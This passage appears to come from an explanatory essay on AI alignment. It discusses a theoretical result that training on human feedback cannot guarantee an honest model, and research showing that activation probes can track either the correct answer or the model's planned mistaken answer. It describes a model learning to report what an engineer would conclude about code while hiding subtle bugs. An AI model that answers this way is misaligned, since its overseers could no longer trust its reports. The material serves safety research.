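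The proof is short because Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a table that lists a policy for every possible situation, with nothing linking the entries. An agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the intended goal in training, where the two goals agree. The method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, so it may produce this one.

They apply the lemma to honesty, using the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The model may learn to report whether the code is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would conclude. The two give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and no training example contains such a bug. Under the theorem, no method of this kind is certain to produce an honest model, even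 with perfect feedback.

Both results depend on the method not favoring any of the agents that do equally well in training. Thorstad rejects this assumption when it is used in counting arguments, and real training has strong biases. The results also show only what may happen, without giving a probability, and they require the agent to be optimal in every new situation, which no real system is.

These results apply only partly to activations. The lemma is about feedback that depends on behaviour. Two agents that behave identically in training can have different activations, so reading those activations afterwards, or using them during training, falls outside the lemma's assumptions. Friedl and colleagues suggest that later work could explore interpretability as a source of feedback.

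Training a probe raises a similar ambiguity, however, because a probe also learns from examples. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Mallen and colleagues found that when the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers still gave the correct answer, while some in later layers switched to the answer the model was about to give.

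Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on Alice's questions as it did in the best layer. Designers can apply this rule without any examples of the model being wrong. But the researchers trusted it partly because they had seen how the probes behaved on Bob's questions, where they knew both the correct answers and the mistakes they had planted.
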